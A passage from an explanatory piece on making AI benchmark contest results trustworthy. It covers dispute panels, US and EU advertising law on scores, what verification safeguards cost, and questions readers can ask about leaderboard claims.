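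Iterate.ai could fix much of this without publishing the tasks. It could deposit them with a university, let a verifier re-score a random sample, and give each company two weeks to comment on its own transcripts. The paper suggests another solution, applying the same method to someone else's public tasks.

Readers also need to see a disclosure before the result. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* states near the top that Google, the model's maker, commissioned the work. It also reports there that the model showed limited creativity and sometimes struggled with citations, though this criticism doesn't prove that the payment had no effect.

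### Handling a dispute

Pupils can usually appeal an exam mark, but Wohnig and colleagues note that AI evaluations generally have no appeals process. The outside contact described earlier deals with signs of misconduct, but most disputes will be about ordinary mistakes, such as a test that rejects a correct repair. The hosting company could use these rules.

| Question | Rule for the invented contest |
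|---|---|
| Who may complain? | Any entrant, task writer, employee or member of the public who can identify a specific error |
| When? | Within 60 days of the certificate, or later with evidence that was not available before |
| Who decides? | Three people from a list that entrants approved before the contest, none with a stake in an entrant or the host |
| What can the complainant see? | Its own transcripts, outputs and verdicts, and the reasons for them |
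| What can the panel see? | Everything the outside custodian holds |
| How long does it take? | Three days to acknowledge the complaint and 30 days to decide, with one appeal on new evidence within 14 days |
| What happens afterwards? | The panel publishes its decision, and the host updates the certificate within two days |

The verifier may explain its work to the panel but shouldn't vote, since the complaint may be about a mistake it missed. Entrants shouldn't vote either, even though TPC's members confirmed decisions about one another's results. In a contest with one first place, almost every entrant would gain from a decision against the leader.

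Suppose the makers of Agent B complain that a hidden test requires an error message that the instructions don't mention. The panel agrees and finds the same fault in five other tasks. The host corrects all six tests and re-scores those tasks for all 40 agents. Agent B gains three passes and Agent A gains one, so Agent A's lead falls from ten tasks to eight. The agents still share first place, and the certificate now shows the old scores, the new scores and the reason for the change. If the host had re-scored only Agent B, the lead would have appeared to fall to seven.

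The panel should withdraw a certificate if the remaining evidence no longer supports the result, or if the entry broke a rule that affected it. The certificate's page should stay online with the reason, as with SPEC's marked results. The panel can give the reason without accusing anyone of cheating, for example, "Withdrawn because customers cannot use the tested version." Entrants should agree in advance to correct their advertising within a week of a withdrawal, because most customers will never visit the certificate's page.

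An entrant with many lawyers could still overwhelm the panel with complaints. The host could limit each entrant to 20 disputed tasks, plus any the panel agrees to add, and publish how many complaints each entrant made and won.

### What the law requires

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires an independent check of an ordinary AI contest score. Their laws mainly affect how companies advertise such scores.

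In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive advertising, and the commission expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025, it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Under its endorsement guides, advertisers should also disclose any connection to an endorser that readers wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the endorser. An advertisement quoting the hosting company's praise for Agent A should therefore mention that Agent A's maker is its largest customer. Competitors can also sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act.

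In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans companies from showing consumers a quality mark without authorization or falsely claiming that a body has approved a product. Another directive requires advertising that names a competitor to compare relevant, verifiable features objectively. A ranking based on secret tasks, with no outside check, could be hard to defend under that rule.

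The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for safety and look for serious risks. A voluntary code of practice that helps companies follow the Act also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. Neither requires companies to verify their scores on software benchmarks.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The commitments deal with severe risks, and companies agreed only to consider outside evaluations where appropriate, so a company could keep its commitments and still publish only the benchmark scores it likes. For now, a contest's own rules have to provide most of the protection.

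### Whether the safeguards cost too much

A small organizer might reasonably object that custodians, verifiers and panels would cost more than the contest. If readers expected all of them, only large companies could afford to run contests, and those companies often have the most serious conflicts.

The safeguards can be much simpler when less is at stake. Suppose a student society tests 12 agents on 50 tasks, and the top two solve 35 and 33. An outsider can review every verdict that could have created the lead by reading the winner's 35 passes and the runner-up's 17 failures. At ten minutes each, this takes less than nine hours. The society may not be able to pay for new runs, but it can call a two-task gap a tie.

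| Safeguard | Small contest | Commercial leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | One page, published before the first scored run | Full rules and a public log of changes, with old and new rankings side by side |
| Interests | A short statement beside the results | A full interest table, with limits on certifying major customers and related companies |
| Results | Every entry's score | Every entry's score, including private variants after a fixed delay |
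| Records | Stored outputs, with a hash emailed to entrants each day | A second copy with an outside custodian as each run ends |
| Alerts | One outside person who receives concerns | Written thresholds and an outside contact who can open an investigation |
| Checking | An outsider reads the verdicts that decided first place | A verifier drawn by lot reads a sample and re-runs the top agents |
| Disputes | 14 days to complain, with an outsider deciding | 60 days to complain, with an independent panel |
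| Certificate | A paragraph stating what the outsider checked | A full certificate with a status page and an expiry date |

A commercial leaderboard can more easily afford the check. Checking the invented contest would cost about $32,000. A similar check every month would cost Arena $384,000 a year, or about 0.4% of its annualized revenue of $100 million. Arena's votes need different checks from software repairs, but even ten times that amount would be under 4% of revenue.

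Delay may be harder to accept than the cost. IOAI's timetable allows up to six weeks between the contest and the awards, and a newer model may come out by then. TPC's old rules offer a compromise. They let a company announce its result as soon as it had filed the full report, while the challenge period was still running. A contest can allow this if announcements show "in review" next to the score.

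An organizer that can't afford an outside check can still publish its results. It should label them "scored by the organizer, with no outside check" and leave out the word "certified".

### Questions for a reader who has only the announcement

1. Which version earned the score, and can customers use it? OpenAI's first o3 score came from a system that they could not buy.
2. Who ran the agent, and who graded its work?
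3. How many attempts, versions and settings did the company try, and did it publish all the results?
4. Would the lead survive another run? If the announcement gives no margin of error, a gap of one or two percentage points may mean nothing.
5. If it says "verified" or "certified", who did the checking, and did they examine the answers, the method or both?
6. Who paid for the contest, who owns the tasks, and does either of them gain if this entrant wins?
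7. Is there a page where readers can find corrections and report an error?
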